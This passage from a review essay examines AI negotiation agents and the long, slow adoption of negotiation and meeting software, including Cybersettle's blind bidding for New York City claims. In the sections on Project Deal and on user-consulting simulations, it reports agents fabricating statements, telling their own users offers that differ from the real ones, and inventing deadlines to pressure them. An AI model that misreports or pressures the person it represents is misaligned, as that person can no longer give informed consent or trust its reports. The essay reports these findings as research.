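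The penalty for being an AI opponent may be harder to remove. The players labelled as AI in Godazgar and colleagues' experiment were actually people, so they were as capable as human opponents. Everyone faced the same opponents for ten rounds and could see how they behaved, yet there was little sign that the gap shrank. Matching human behaviour was not enough to remove the penalty in that time. Months of dealing with an agent that firmly rejected poor offers might remove it, but an experiment this short could not show that.

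A more capable model does not by itself resolve concerns about who owns the system, who can read the interviews and who chose the rule for dividing the gains. It may make them more pressing, since a more persuasive model can do more damage if it is secretly biased towards one side. The remedies are mostly institutional. The parties can choose the provider together and share its fee. The provider can publish its rule, promise in the contract not to reuse what it learns, and let an outside auditor compare hundreds of its proposals to see whether one kind of party, such as employers or large sellers, regularly gets the better deal.

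Such checks would be useful even if people did not demand them. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT kept almost three-quarters of its influence over people who had just read that it was biased against their party. Negotiators who suspect a mediator of favouring the other side may therefore still follow much of its advice.

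## Will people let an agent bargain for them?

An agent that handles a whole negotiation can commit the person who delegated it to a deal they have never seen, whereas someone who follows a mediator's advice can still read the terms before signing.

The buyer who entered the wrong weights, for example, could still refuse package A after seeing it. An agent allowed to sign anything that scored above the existing deal would have accepted the package, and the buyer would have lost 20 points before discovering the mistake.

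Delegation saves time, though, and spares people the haggling that put off users of Negotiation Assistant. The other side also doesn't have to join a shared system, because an agent can bargain with a person or another agent.

### Advisor, coach or delegate

The experiment in *Choose Your Agent* put 243 people into groups of three to trade coloured chips. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, and players knew only their own values. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the computer picked one of them at random.

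Every group played three games, one with an advisor, one with a coach and one with a delegate, all built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players decided on every turn whether to use the help, and the other players could not see who was using it. Players could read the delegate's reasons but could not stop it.

The researchers measured each group's gain as a share of the largest gain possible with its chips. In an earlier experiment, groups without AI achieved 53.7 per cent of that maximum.

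| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who would choose it for another game | 44.0% | 15.2% | 19.3% |
| Players who used it for at least one offer | 72.0% | 61.7% | 64.6% |
| Share of offers made with it | 54.9% | 43.4% | 48.5% |
| Share of replies to offers made with it | 28.5% | 27.3% | 26.4% |
| Change in the group's share of the possible gain | +0.6 points | +2.6 points | +8.4 points |
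| Joint gain per trade, offer made with AI | 3.20 | 2.90 | 3.29 |
| Joint gain per trade, offer made without AI | 2.68 | 2.75 | 3.11 |

People liked the advisor best, and 21.4 per cent wanted no AI at all, but only the delegate noticeably raised the group's gain. The evidence for that increase is weak. If the delegate made no difference, a gap this large would still occur by chance about one time in thirty (p = 0.033), or one in ten after correcting for testing three kinds of help.

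The gain is also suspiciously large. People who used the delegate for about half their offers captured about 62 per cent of the possible gain, more than the 59.5 per cent captured by simulated groups made up entirely of these agents. Either people chose well when to delegate, or part of the result is luck.

*Choose Your Agent* attributes the delegate's advantage to the absence of a "human filter", meaning that nobody could make its offers more cautious. Of the people who asked the advisor for an offer, 29.4 per cent edited it before sending it. Their edits shrank the trade more often than they enlarged it, which moved it towards the cautious swaps people make without help. The coach had even less influence. Only 30.5 per cent of its users changed their offer after reading its comments, and when replying to someone else's offer, they kept their first decision 96 per cent of the time.

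This explanation accounts for less than it seems to. The trades that began with the advisor's help were nearly as good and as numerous as the delegate's (158 compared with 160). Most of the difference in gain per trade came from offers that people made by hand, which were much better in the delegate games. If those offers had been only as good as in the advisor games, the average trade would have been worth 2.96 in the delegate games, compared with 2.94 in the advisor games. People may have delegated the hard turns and kept the easy ones, or they may have learned from the delegate's bolder offers. But they saw almost as many successful AI offers in the advisor games and did not seem to learn from them.

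Players who never used the delegate for an offer gained 21.6 per cent more than players in games without AI, and slightly more than players who did delegate. If this effect is real, each player has a reason to leave delegating to the others. But the evidence for it is weak (p = 0.054 before correction), and these players chose to go without help, so they may have been better traders anyway.

Preferring the advisor was reasonable. Participants did not learn from the instructions that the model outperformed people. The delegate's estimated benefit to an individual was about 16 per cent, or roughly 70 cents on the average bonus of $4.50, and many people would give up that much to make their own decisions.

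The set-up also favoured the delegate. The model took about ten seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, which left the advisor's users less time to read and edit. Because nobody knew who was using AI, the delegate's offers were not subject to the penalty that Godazgar and colleagues found for players labelled as AI.

### A week of trading at Anthropic

Unlike people in the chip game, the participants in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) could not take back control on the next turn. In December 2025, 69 employees of the AI company let agents built on its model Claude buy and sell their belongings for a week. Each employee received $100 to spend and took less than ten minutes to tell Claude what to sell or buy, at what prices, and how to bargain.

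The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to hand over the goods. Most said they would do it again, and 46 per cent said they would pay for such a service.

This shows that some people will hand over a whole negotiation, but these people were unusual in that they had volunteered, worked for a company that sells the technology, and were spending its money. The stakes were also small, since half the items sold for $12 or less. Anthropic has an interest in favourable results, although it published several unfavourable ones and says it would not recommend deploying agents this way in the real world.

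One unfavourable result was that agents made things up. While arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, an agent claimed to have been busy moving into a new home. Nobody minded, but a false statement about the condition of a used car would be more serious.

### Worse prices that people rated as fair

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once and did not tell the employees how they differed. Two versions used only Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

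Employees with Opus agents made about two more deals each than those with Haiku agents. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. These differences are substantial, since the average price was about $20. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

Yet people rated the deals equally fair. On a seven-point scale, where 4 meant balanced and each end meant unfair to one side, Haiku's deals averaged 4.06 and Opus's averaged 4.05.

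An owner who wanted to get rid of the bike may be happy with $38 and can't tell from the deal that another agent would have got $65. Similarly, if the buyer's agent in the worked example brings back package A, the buyer can see a gain of ten points over the midpoints, but not that package C, worth 15 points more, might also have been available.

Still, the evidence that people did not notice is weaker than the matching averages suggest, and some may well have noticed. The scale has an unfair end for each party, so a deal that shortchanged a buyer and one that shortchanged a seller could cancel out in the average. The survey also asked people to rank what they had bought and sold in each version. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku one. With so few people, the difference would have been statistically significant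 only if at least 20 had preferred Opus.

People who preferred the Haiku result may have had good reason. The agents bought different things in each version, and someone might reasonably prefer a book they wanted, even at a poor price, to a bargain on a lamp they had no use for. Anthropic carried out only the deals from the version in which every agent was Opus, so nobody had to honor a deal that Haiku had made.

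Even so, people's acceptance of a deal and satisfaction with it don't show whether they could have done better. The high acceptance rate and satisfaction in Yang and Nyarko's web-domain experiment have this limitation too. Finding out requires comparing the deal with the alternatives, as Anthropic did by running the same market four times.

Telling a weaker agent to bargain hard may not make up for its weakness. In Project Deal, sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from their higher asking prices. Buyers who asked for the same did not pay less. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel in which agents traded books, also found that the model made more difference than the instructions. But according to Anthropic, Imas, Lee and Misra found in 2025 that people's prompting did affect their agents' performance, so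 the question is still open.

### What people say they would hand over

Surveys suggest that the public is much less willing to give up the final decision. Gartner (2026) asked 322 American consumers, and at most 11 per cent would let AI make purchase decisions, even for cheap things like household supplies. In an Accenture survey reported by Chain Store Age, 9 per cent would let an agent complete purchases on its own, while 32 per cent would let it choose within set limits if they made the payment themselves.

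Young people are more willing. According to Practical Ecommerce, 27 per cent of Generation Z respondents in a February 2026 Ipsos survey would let an agent choose and buy a product without their approval.

Survey answers depend heavily on the question. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports a survey for the marketing agency Croud in which three in four people said they would use an AI-powered instant checkout in at least one category, so someone who would let AI reorder only toothpaste counts as a yes. Many more people also say they would use AI to shop than have tried it. In research described by CXM (2026), 58 per cent were open to placing an order through an AI assistant, but only 6 per cent had done so.

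Most of these questions were about shopping, where people notice if an agent buys the wrong shoes. In a negotiation, they may never learn that the agent conceded too much, and may therefore be too relaxed about delegating. Blockport's *74% Trust AI to Shop, 9% Allow Fully Autonomous Purchases* lists deal negotiation among the low-risk tasks that consumers hand over most readily. A survey by Visa and Morning Consult, also covered by Chain Store Age, found that 88 per cent of 512 American business decision-makers would permit AI agents to negotiate with other AI agents. But Visa stands to profit from such transactions, and people who would let an agent negotiate might not let it sign.

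Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked about a wider range of tasks in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*. Between April and July 2026, they asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of each of nine tasks, from booking travel to managing money, they would want AI to do if it could do all of it. Respondents chose "the entire amount" 15 per cent of the time and "none" 16 per cent. For personal finance, the figures were 17 and 19 per cent.

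Trust in the AI agent was strongly associated with wanting it to do more, but concern about privacy was not, once the researchers accounted for other factors. When people described in their own words how the AI should work, only 8.8 per cent of their answers included an explicit request for review, approval or some other form of control. This is surprisingly low compared with surveys in which most people want the final say, perhaps because people take approval for granted until someone asks about it.

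A small experiment supports this reading. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use an agent for five everyday tasks, including writing and sending an email to a professor. The students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting on a five-point scale. The average was 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other tasks. All 20 complained that the agent had sent the email without checking with them, including one who acknowledged telling it to send the email once it was written.

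Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, meaning that people regret an action the agent took without their approval, even if it was done well. The email also received the lowest rating for success, so its quality may explain some of the discomfort. But the students were much more relaxed about letting the agent choose which version of an assignment to submit, where a mistake could have had worse consequences, because they could check its choice before acting on it. An offer in a negotiation is more like the email because it goes to another person, who learns something from it even if the agent withdraws it.

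### What stronger models would change

Much more capable models have since replaced those used in the chip game and Project Deal. This matters most for how much people can gain by letting an agent bargain for them. In simulation, Gemini 2.5 Flash captured 60 per cent of the possible gain, only about six percentage points more than people did, so people who insisted on making their own offers gave up little. They would give up more if the model could find most of the remaining trades.

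Better models may also make it easier for people to state their preferences, but the models still depend on what people tell them. In Project Swap, Claude had a five-minute chat with each participant and then ranked ten books. Its ranking agreed with the participant's own on 61 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this result surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it concluded that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about people, not because they traded badly.

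The disadvantage of having the weaker agent could remain even if both sides' models improve equally, because it depends on the difference between them. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) warns that people with more resources could use better agents to dominate others. It mentions two proposed remedies, a baseline service for everyone and a system of credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability, but says an easy solution is unlikely. Matching agents by ability would also be hard for a tenant and a landlord, who can't each switch to a better-matched opponent.

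### Limits, vetoes and second opinions

A spending limit is the simplest safeguard and prevents the worst mistakes. A buyer who caps the price of a bike at $70 can't pay $200. But the cap doesn't stop the buyer from paying $65 when the seller would have accepted $38, and a seller who learns the cap may push the price up to it. In a negotiation over several issues, the limit should apply to the whole package, because an agent can respect a cap on price and still concede too much on the delivery date.

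A right to cancel lets people undo mistakes they discover later. In a survey reported by Retail Dive, 42 per cent of American millennials said they would let an agent spend up to $250 if they could return the purchase within seven days, compared with about a third without that safeguard. The difference is modest, and a negotiated contract is harder to cancel than a retail purchase because the other side may already have turned down another customer.

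*Choose Your Agent* suggests a veto window, in which the agent shows the user a proposed trade and makes it unless the user objects in time. This could combine the delegate's bolder offers with some of the advisor's control, but the researchers have not tested it. The window will save little time for people who check every trade and add no protection for those who check none. Because silence would count as consent, a high acceptance rate would be even weaker evidence that people approve of the trades than it is when they have to click a button.

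Simulations suggest that involving a user helps only if the user contributes something. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations between agents built on newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. In some, one agent could consult its user, played by another language model, and needed the user's consent to a deal. That side's payoff was 13.7 per cent higher on average than when the agent worked alone from written instructions. The gain was 7.0 per cent when the user took part only in an opening conversation, and there was none when the user left everything to the agent.

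The gain came mostly from tougher haggling. It was 36 per cent in a game about a single price and 26 per cent in one about splitting $100, but close to zero in the two games where players could benefit by trading different items. So involving the user seems to win a larger share without making the agreement more efficient. If both sides involved their users, much of the advantage might cancel out.

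Consulting the user also created a new problem, because agents misled or pressured the person they were working for in 14.3 per cent of games. One reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48, and another invented a two-minute deadline. A user misled in this way hasn't really approved the deal. The approval screen should therefore show the actual offer, copied directly from the negotiation, next to the agent's description.

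Users cannot tell from any of these safeguards whether they missed a better deal. They need a comparison, such as the prices of similar deals or the result of a simulated negotiation with a different agent. This is practical for used bikes, which have many comparable sales, but much less so for a company merger.

The two sides could instead share one neutral agent, so that neither has a weaker one. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea with simulated users who had to share a resource, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Those users were closer to colleagues than to opponents, so the result may not carry over to a buyer and a seller. But it is consistent with what happened to Goh and colleagues, whose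 separate bargaining programs missed trades because each counted only its own side's points. A shared agent could count both sides' points, if both sides agreed to use it.

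## Why negotiation and group software was seldom adopted

A shared agent is useful only if both sides agree to use it, and people have seldom agreed to use negotiation software of any kind. After decades of mostly encouraging experiments, most buyers, sellers, unions and employers still negotiated without it. The need for the other side's agreement can't be the only reason, because software for meetings inside a single organisation also spread slowly, even though its users had no opponent to persuade.

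### What Inspire's users said they would do

Kersten and Noronha expected people to value Inspire mainly as a teaching tool, but the questionnaire answers surprised them. After negotiating over bicycle parts, 205 users said whether they would use Inspire or a similar system to practise, to prepare for a real negotiation, or to conduct one.

| Users | Number who answered | Would practise with it | Would prepare with it | Would negotiate with it |
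|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 205 | 90% | 83% | 61% |
| Canada | 61 | 92% | 85% | 56% |
| China | 50 | 88% | 76% | 74% |
| India | 15 | 100% | 100% | 47% |
| United States | 13 | 85% | 77% | 54% |
| Finland | 8 | 63% | 88% | 50% |

Users found Inspire easy to use, rating it 2.3 on a scale from 1 (extremely easy) to 7, but many would have used it only to prepare. All 15 Indian users, mostly executives and engineers, would have practised and prepared with it, but only seven would have used it in a real negotiation. Preparing is a smaller step because a negotiator can do it without anyone else's permission and without telling the other side.

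Kersten and Noronha concluded that people wanted negotiation software and that many more systems would follow. More did follow, but Kersten and Lai concluded in a 2007 overview that few had been used successfully in real negotiations. Most, including Inspire, were used for teaching and research.

The figure of 61 per cent was not a good forecast of adoption. Saying yes on a questionnaire did not commit anyone to using the software. People who lost interest in Inspire early were also less likely to reach the questionnaire, which came after the negotiation. Even if all 61 per cent meant it, each would still have needed a negotiating partner who was willing to use the software too.

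### A theory made for one user

The standard theory of software adoption doesn't account for software that a second negotiator must also agree to use. The technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis published in 1989, predicts that people will intend to use a program if they find it useful and easy to use, and that they will mostly act on that intention. This is a sensible explanation of why an accountant starts using a spreadsheet, which requires no one else's agreement. But a buyer who finds a negotiation system useful and easy to use still can't use it if the seller refuses.

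Most experiments hide this problem because the researchers pair people up in advance. Turel and Yuan report that Vetschera and colleagues analysed about 1,200 responses from students who had used Inspire. The students' opinion of the system only very weakly affected whether they intended to use it.

Turel and Yuan tested a version of the model that includes the other side. They asked 500 senior managers in Ontario for a telephone interview, and 72 agreed, 40 from manufacturing and service companies and 32 from labour unions. None of them negotiated through a web-based system, so the interviewer described one and read out statements for them to rate from 1 to 5. One was that their negotiating partner would refuse to use such a system.

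How useful the managers thought the system was, together with their general attitude to it, explained 37.4 per cent of the variation in their interest in using it. Adding their answer about what they expected of their partner raised this to 45.7 per cent. This expectation had about as strong an effect as the system's perceived usefulness.

This supports the adoption view, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the figures. Only one manager in seven took part, and none of those who did had a system to accept or reject. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a manager who dislikes negotiating online may assume everyone else does too.

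The survey also measured usefulness narrowly. Its six statements covered travel, scheduling, structure, cost, speed and business relationships, and none was about whether the software would produce better terms. The results therefore concern online negotiation in general more than machine-proposed agreements. Managers who had seen a program find a valuable trade might have cared less about what their partner thought.

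Lim surveyed 92 managers in Singapore about adopting negotiation software, according to Turel and Yuan. Pressure from colleagues, suppliers and clients predicted whether the managers intended to adopt it, as did having the resources to use it. Their attitude to the software and how useful they thought it was did not matter much.

In a separate paper, Turel and Yuan write that most business users have not accepted commercial e-negotiation services, and that researchers have missed the reasons because they usually ignore how commercial negotiations work in practice.

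### Using it in front of other people

The Delft team behind the Pocket Negotiator wanted to know when people would feel comfortable using such a device. It made short films of five situations:

- a job applicant prepares on a train
- an employee secretly consults the device while renegotiating a contract with her boss
- a couple sort out their preferences before buying a house
- a buyer negotiates for a house by telephone
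- a couple openly use the device at a car dealer's

In an online survey, people then said how acceptable the device was in each situation. Of the 120 who completed it, 31 watched the films and the rest saw still pictures with a written description.

Acceptance depended heavily on the situation. Respondents were most comfortable with the telephone call and the train, and they were mildly positive about the car dealer and the couple at home. Ratings for the meeting with the boss averaged 3.06 on a seven-point scale, below the midpoint. People wrote that using the device there would be rude, dishonest or embarrassing, or would make the employee look unable to think for herself.

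It isn't clear what people objected to in that meeting. The employee told her boss that she was only taking notes, so some respondents may have minded the lie more than the device. The couple at the car dealership also negotiated face to face, but they used the device openly and could easily take their business elsewhere.

In all five situations, the best predictor of whether people intended to use the device was whether they thought people important to them would want them to use it. For the car dealer, no other factor in the analysis improved the prediction. But the analysis left out how useful people found the device, so it can't show that other people's opinions matter more than usefulness.

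The team had expected young people to mind less, but a discussion with 20 secondary-school students suggested otherwise. Some thought using the device with a boss would be very strange, but fine if everyone had one. If most people reason like this, the software could stay unpopular for years simply because it is unusual, then spread quickly once enough people use it.

### Meeting rooms that saved time

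Companies that tried electronic meeting rooms reported large savings. IBM introduced them with the University of Arizona, which had developed the GroupSystems software. *Experience at IBM with group support systems* reports a 56 per cent saving in working hours at one site. People who had used the system before rated the process more highly than newcomers did, although those who disliked it may not have come back. *Field study into the organizational application of group support systems* found that the software raised productivity by 55 per cent at a large insurance company.

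*IBM's Experiences with GroupSystems* reports that IBM used the software for internal planning and for sessions with associates and customers, and that negotiation was among the activities the software could help with. In *Electronic Meeting System Experience at IBM*, Vogel, Nunamaker and colleagues describe a study at four IBM sites of which tools groups used and how facilitators ran the sessions. In *Implementing electronic meeting systems at IBM*, Grohowski, McGoff and colleagues recount three years of introducing the system. Arizona researchers took part in much of this work, so they were partly evaluating their own product.

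Despite such large savings, the rooms may have failed to become very popular because planning a session and writing it up can take much of the time saved in the meeting. Suppose ten people would normally meet for four hours, or 40 working hours in total, and the software cuts this by 56 per cent, or about 22 hours. If a facilitator spends two eight-hour days planning the session and writing it up, the net saving is only about six hours, and the organisation still has to pay for the room.

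Nobody knows exactly how many organisations used such systems. Lewis, Bajwa and colleagues (2007) note in *A Cross-Regional Exploration of Barriers to the Adoption and Use* that there were practically no large-scale studies of adoption.

Figures cited in *A Tale of Two Cities* (Agres, de Vreede and Briggs) suggest that the Dutch market was small and had stopped growing. Maintenance contracts peaked at 29 in 1999. Between 1998 and 2001, the number of new contracts fell by half, and as many organisations dropped contracts as signed new ones.

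*Organizational Adoption and Diffusion of Electronic Meeting Systems* (Munkvold and Anson, 2001) describes a large company that had been fairly successful in spreading Lotus Notes and NetMeeting but struggled to spread GroupSystems. All three need several users, so resistance to group software in general doesn't fully explain the difficulty with GroupSystems. A plausible reason is that people can share a document or join an online meeting without changing how they work together, whereas GroupSystems requires them to plan and run their meetings differently.

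### When the organiser moves on

Agres and colleagues compared two Dutch organisations that had adopted meeting software. One kept using it and the other largely stopped.

The Rotterdam port authority began using the software in May 1999 to train the fire, police, health and environmental services for disasters. Trainers presented an unfolding emergency and judged how the trainees responded. Previously they had used flip charts and sticky notes, which left no record, so at least five senior trainers had to attend every session. The software saved all the responses, so one trainer could run a session and send the results to the other services, and the port could train more people.

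The Ministry of Foreign Affairs in The Hague equipped a room that any department could use for any purpose, from regional policy to career development. Every session needed a booking, a plan of its own and a facilitator, and the ministry trained about 25 people for that role. Then the system's main supporter moved to another job. The budgets for training and facilitation ran out, and people soon used the room much less.

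Agres and colleagues attribute the difference to routine. The port's staff repeated the same steps each time, so they remembered how to use the software and knew they would need it again. The software also saved them time, and they thought it improved their chances of promotion. At the ministry, few people could predict when they would next need the room.

Two cases can't establish a general rule. The person who had championed the software at the port was still in his job, an advantage the ministry had lost. The port's staff expected to continue without him and had arranged to take over from one another, but had not yet had to.

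Still, the comparison fits the adoption view better than the reasonable-refusal view. Ministry staff had no strong feelings about the software, and nothing in the interviews suggests that they stopped using it because it led to bad decisions. But this is only weak evidence about machine-proposed agreements, because the software mostly organised people's own ideas and proposed few answers they could reject.

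Most people negotiate too rarely for software to become part of their routine. A company that renews 200 supply contracts a year could use it regularly, but a family that buys a house every fifteen years would have to relearn it each time.

### Procedures instead of experts

Arizona's researchers facilitated more than 4,000 projects with their software in about a dozen years. They had plenty of experts, which many organisations that wanted to use the software lacked.

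Briggs, De Vreede and Nunamaker (2003), in *Collaboration Engineering with ThinkLets to Pursue Sustained Success with Group Support Systems*, argue that people found it hard to understand what a tool was supposed to do for their group, even when they could learn which button to press. Organisations therefore relied on expert facilitators, who were expensive to hire or train and took their knowledge with them when they left.

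Having a facilitator did not guarantee success either. Researchers collected 15 accounts of failed sessions, many from facilitators who admitted their own mistakes. In one session, a manager who had already settled the annual budget asked a group to set spending priorities and then overruled its choices. The participants rebelled, and the manager soon lost a vote of no confidence and had to resign. Negotiators could similarly worry that software chosen by the other side is meant to get them to endorse a decision already made.

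Briggs and colleagues responded by dividing an expert's methods into small, repeatable procedures called thinkLets. Each one specifies a tool, its settings and what to tell the group. For example, a thinkLet for shortening a list of 80 ideas might have everyone choose their five favourites. It would show the leader how to set up the vote and include the exact instructions to read out. An expert can combine several thinkLets into a process for a recurring task, which the organisation's own staff can then run without being experts.

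*Two Case Studies of Achieving Repeatable Team Performance through Collaboration Engineering* (de Vreede, 2014) reports early pilot projects in two organisations, where participants found the new processes more productive and effective than their usual ones. But a pilot can't show whether people will keep using a process after its designers leave, which was the original problem. Nine years after Briggs and colleagues proposed the remedy, *Facilitation Roles and Responsibilities for Sustained Collaboration Support in Organizations* (Kolfschoten, Niederman and colleagues, 2012) still described such software as slow to develop lasting communities of users.

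Packaged procedures work better for routine meetings than for negotiations. A facilitator can read the same instructions to every group that has to shorten a list, but a negotiator's next step depends on what the other side has just said.

### What a conversational AI changes

Conversational AI could remove some of these obstacles, partly because many people already use it for other things. It helps most by reducing the effort of setting up. Inspire's users had to rate issues and options that someone had already written out, whereas Yang and Nyarko's language model needed only a short interview.

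Reducing the effort of using group software may not be enough to get it adopted. Web-based meeting software removed the need for a special room and let people use it cheaply from anywhere. But researchers who interviewed nine organisations concluded that adopting it still required carefully planned changes to long-established ways of holding meetings.

A language model also reduces the need for an expert, because users can describe the problem and ask what to do without knowing which tool suits which stage of a negotiation. But an organisation still needs someone to decide who takes part, who may read the conversations and what to do when the model makes a mistake. If that person leaves, the organisation could abandon an AI system just as the ministry abandoned its meeting room.

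Lawyers, mediators, union officials and purchasing managers often decide how a negotiation is run, so software is hard to introduce without their support. Kersten and Noronha suspected that these practitioners were sceptical because they saw negotiation as an art as much as a science. Practitioners also feared losing the cues from body language, although Inspire's users often liked not having to meet because it spared them the stress of a hard sell.

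The Delft team asked 12 experts, including negotiation trainers, lawyers, a judge and union representatives, about negotiation support software. Most opposed using it on a device during face-to-face negotiations, mainly because a negotiator can't pay attention to the device and the other person at the same time. They were much more positive about using it for preparation and training. This suggests that many gatekeepers object to using the software during face-to-face negotiations, not to the software itself.

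A client can now partly bypass the gatekeeper, for example by privately asking an AI system whether a lawyer's draft concedes too much. But if the lawyer is conducting the talks, the client still has to persuade the lawyer to propose different terms.

Unequal benefit matters less when the work takes less time. A purchasing manager might spend three minutes on an interview that benefits only the employer, but not an hour. The manager may still worry about what the interview reveals, such as how much more they would have paid. A better model doesn't remove that worry, and people may tell it more than they would have entered on a form. The employer could help by keeping the interviews private and giving the manager credit for any improvement in the deal.

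The need for the other side's consent is the obstacle that conversational AI changes least. Recent experiments mostly avoid this obstacle, since everyone in Project Deal and the web-domain experiment had already signed up to take part. Like Inspire's users, the business decision-makers in Visa's survey who would let AI agents negotiate with each other have so far only said they are willing.

People can use AI privately without the other side's consent. Inspire's users and the Delft experts also found private use easiest to accept, so it will probably spread first. But a private adviser has to guess the other side's preferences, so it may miss the best trades.

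For a neutral system, Turel and Yuan suggest ways to make each side more confident that the other will agree to use it. Providers could build the system into a website that both sides already use, or work with a business association that both trust. Companies could also add a contract clause committing them to online mediation if a dispute arises. When they sign the contract, neither company knows which of them will later want a mediator, so neither has much reason to suspect the other's motives for proposing the clause.

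## Where machine-proposed terms are used in practice

General Electric's oil and gas division tried a version of that clause in its purchasing contracts in Italy. The clause sent small disputes with suppliers to an online procedure that began with Cybersettle, the commercial service for money claims. Insurers and New York City also used Cybersettle, which is one of the few cases where outsiders can see the results of a program setting the terms of real settlements.

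### How blind bidding works

In blind bidding, each side gives a program a secret figure, and the program announces a settlement only if the two figures are close enough. The idea came from a 1995 insurance case, according to Government Technology's *Virtual Arbitration*. Charles Brofman, a trial lawyer in the case, and the opposing lawyer both knew the claim was worth far less than the $1 million demanded, but neither wanted to name a realistic figure first. They wrote their figures down and handed them to a court clerk, who would give a thumbs-up if the two were within a few thousand dollars of each other and otherwise destroy the papers. The figures were within $1,000, so the lawyers split the difference and settled within minutes.

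Brofman and James Burchetta took the idea online in 1998. In the system described in their patent, *Computerized dispute resolution system and method*, the paying side enters up to three offers and the claimant's lawyer enters up to three demands. The program compares the first offer with the first demand, then the second with the second, and so on. In one version, the claim settles at the midpoint if the offer is at least 70 per cent of the demand or within $5,000 of it. The table applies this rule to bids from the patent.

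| Round | Demand | Offer | Offer as a share of the demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 | $40,000 | 20% | no settlement |
| 2 | $150,000 | $60,000 | 40% | no settlement |
| 3 | $100,000 | $80,000 | 80% | settles at $90,000 |

Neither side ever learns the other's failed bids, because the program deletes them.

The claimant's lawyer has to agree beforehand to accept any settlement as binding, so neither side can refuse the amount after seeing it. Each side therefore consents to a range of amounts. For example, an insurer that offers $70,000 may have to pay as much as $85,000, because a demand of $100,000 would still trigger a settlement. Likewise, a claimant who demands $100,000 may get only $85,000.

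The parties bid in dollars on a single issue, so the program needs no weights that could be wrong. It offers them a safe way to be candid. Michael Aaronson, who ran New York City's claims bureau, told Government Technology that the city had been reluctant to reveal its best figure before a lawsuit, because the claimant would treat that figure as the starting point if the case went to court. With blind bidding, the city could bid its best figure immediately and lose nothing if the bid failed.

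### Bids that anticipate the rule

The tolerance in the rule settles cases in which the two figures nearly meet, but bidders can anticipate it when they choose their figures. Gabuthy and Marchand (2004), in *Does Resorting to Online Dispute Resolution Promote Agreements?*, tested the tolerance's effect with 160 students in Lyon, who bargained for 40 rounds as claimants or defendants. Each knew only their own limit. In some sessions, a case settled only if the offer reached the demand, and the defendant then paid the demand. In others, a case also settled, at the midpoint of the two bids, if the offer plus 30 per cent reached the demand.

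Their theory predicts that a defendant who would pay up to 100 points will offer 100 without the tolerance and 79 with it. Adding 30 per cent to 79 gives about 103, so the lower offer offsets nearly all of the tolerance.

The students behaved much as predicted. The tolerance lowered defendants' offers by about 15 points where the two sides' limits usually left plenty of room for a deal, and by about 6 where they left less. Claimants' demands did not change significantly. When there was plenty of room, the two sides' published average earnings added up to 37.6 points a round without the tolerance and 32.7 with it. When there was less room, they added up to 22.1 either way, although claimants got more of the total with the tolerance.

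Claims lawyers may behave differently from students who meet a stranger for one round. A lawyer whose client needs the money may not want to risk a failed bid to gain a few hundred dollars. Still, the experiment shows that a program's rule can look generous when applied to existing bids but make the next bids worse.

### New York City's claims

New York started using Cybersettle in February 2004 for claims such as falls on broken sidewalks and injuries at school. The city faced about 24,000 claims a year and expected to put 9,000 through the system in the first year, according to PropertyCasualty360's *New York City Settling Claims Via The Web* (2004). The city would pay Cybersettle $100 for each settlement. In the first case to settle, the city paid $17,500 for a child's wrist, broken in a fall from monkey bars. The lawyer telephoned because he was away from his computer.

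In about 90 days, the city reached 200 settlements, averaging a little over $11,000. Aaronson compared this with an average of $27,500 for the same types of claim when litigated, and counted the difference of about $16,000 per claim as a saving.

This comparison probably overstates the software's effect. Claims that are easy to value tend to settle early, and a lawyer with a strong case has more reason to hold out for a trial. Heriberto Barbot, the deputy comptroller in charge of claims, told PropertyCasualty360 that the city settled 98 per cent of its cases anyway. If that rate applied to these claims, about 196 of the 200 would have settled without Cybersettle, though later and at greater cost.

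The lower payments are also not a joint gain, since every dollar the city saves on a settlement is a dollar less for the injured person. The claimant may still be better off with $11,000 now than with $27,500 after years in court and a large legal bill, but the city's figures can't show how often that was true.

People may have agreed on some of the settlements before the program proposed them. Indisputably's *Cybersettle and the Value of Online Dispute Resolution* describes a lawyer who handled many claims against the city. According to the lawyer, he and the city's adjuster first agreed on a reasonable figure by talking, then put it into the program, which returned the same figure. The adjuster could then point to the program if anyone asked why the city had paid that much. This is one lawyer's experience, and nobody knows how common it was. But it suggests that such software can be useful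 to adjusters even when it doesn't determine the amount, because a neutral-looking number helps them defend a payment.

Aaronson called it "a huge jump" to convince the city's staff that they could get an equally good settlement without a conversation. The pilot still grew, and Westfair Online later reported that Cybersettle had agreed to handle all 24,000 new claims a year as well as the backlog.

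In 2011, the city dropped Cybersettle. *Is a Computer Better Than You at Negotiating?*, a blog post from the law review MTLR, reports that a new comptroller, John Liu, found that the city's own adjusters could do the same work by telephone and projected a saving of $600,000 a year. The previous comptroller had claimed that Cybersettle saved the city $33.4 million from 2004 through 2008. MTLR calls these numbers politically charged, but both could be roughly right, because settling online may cost far less than going to court and still cost more than having an adjuster settle by telephone.

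The city left because it thought people could reach similar settlements for less money. These accounts contain no evidence that it disliked the settlements.

### How many claimants took part

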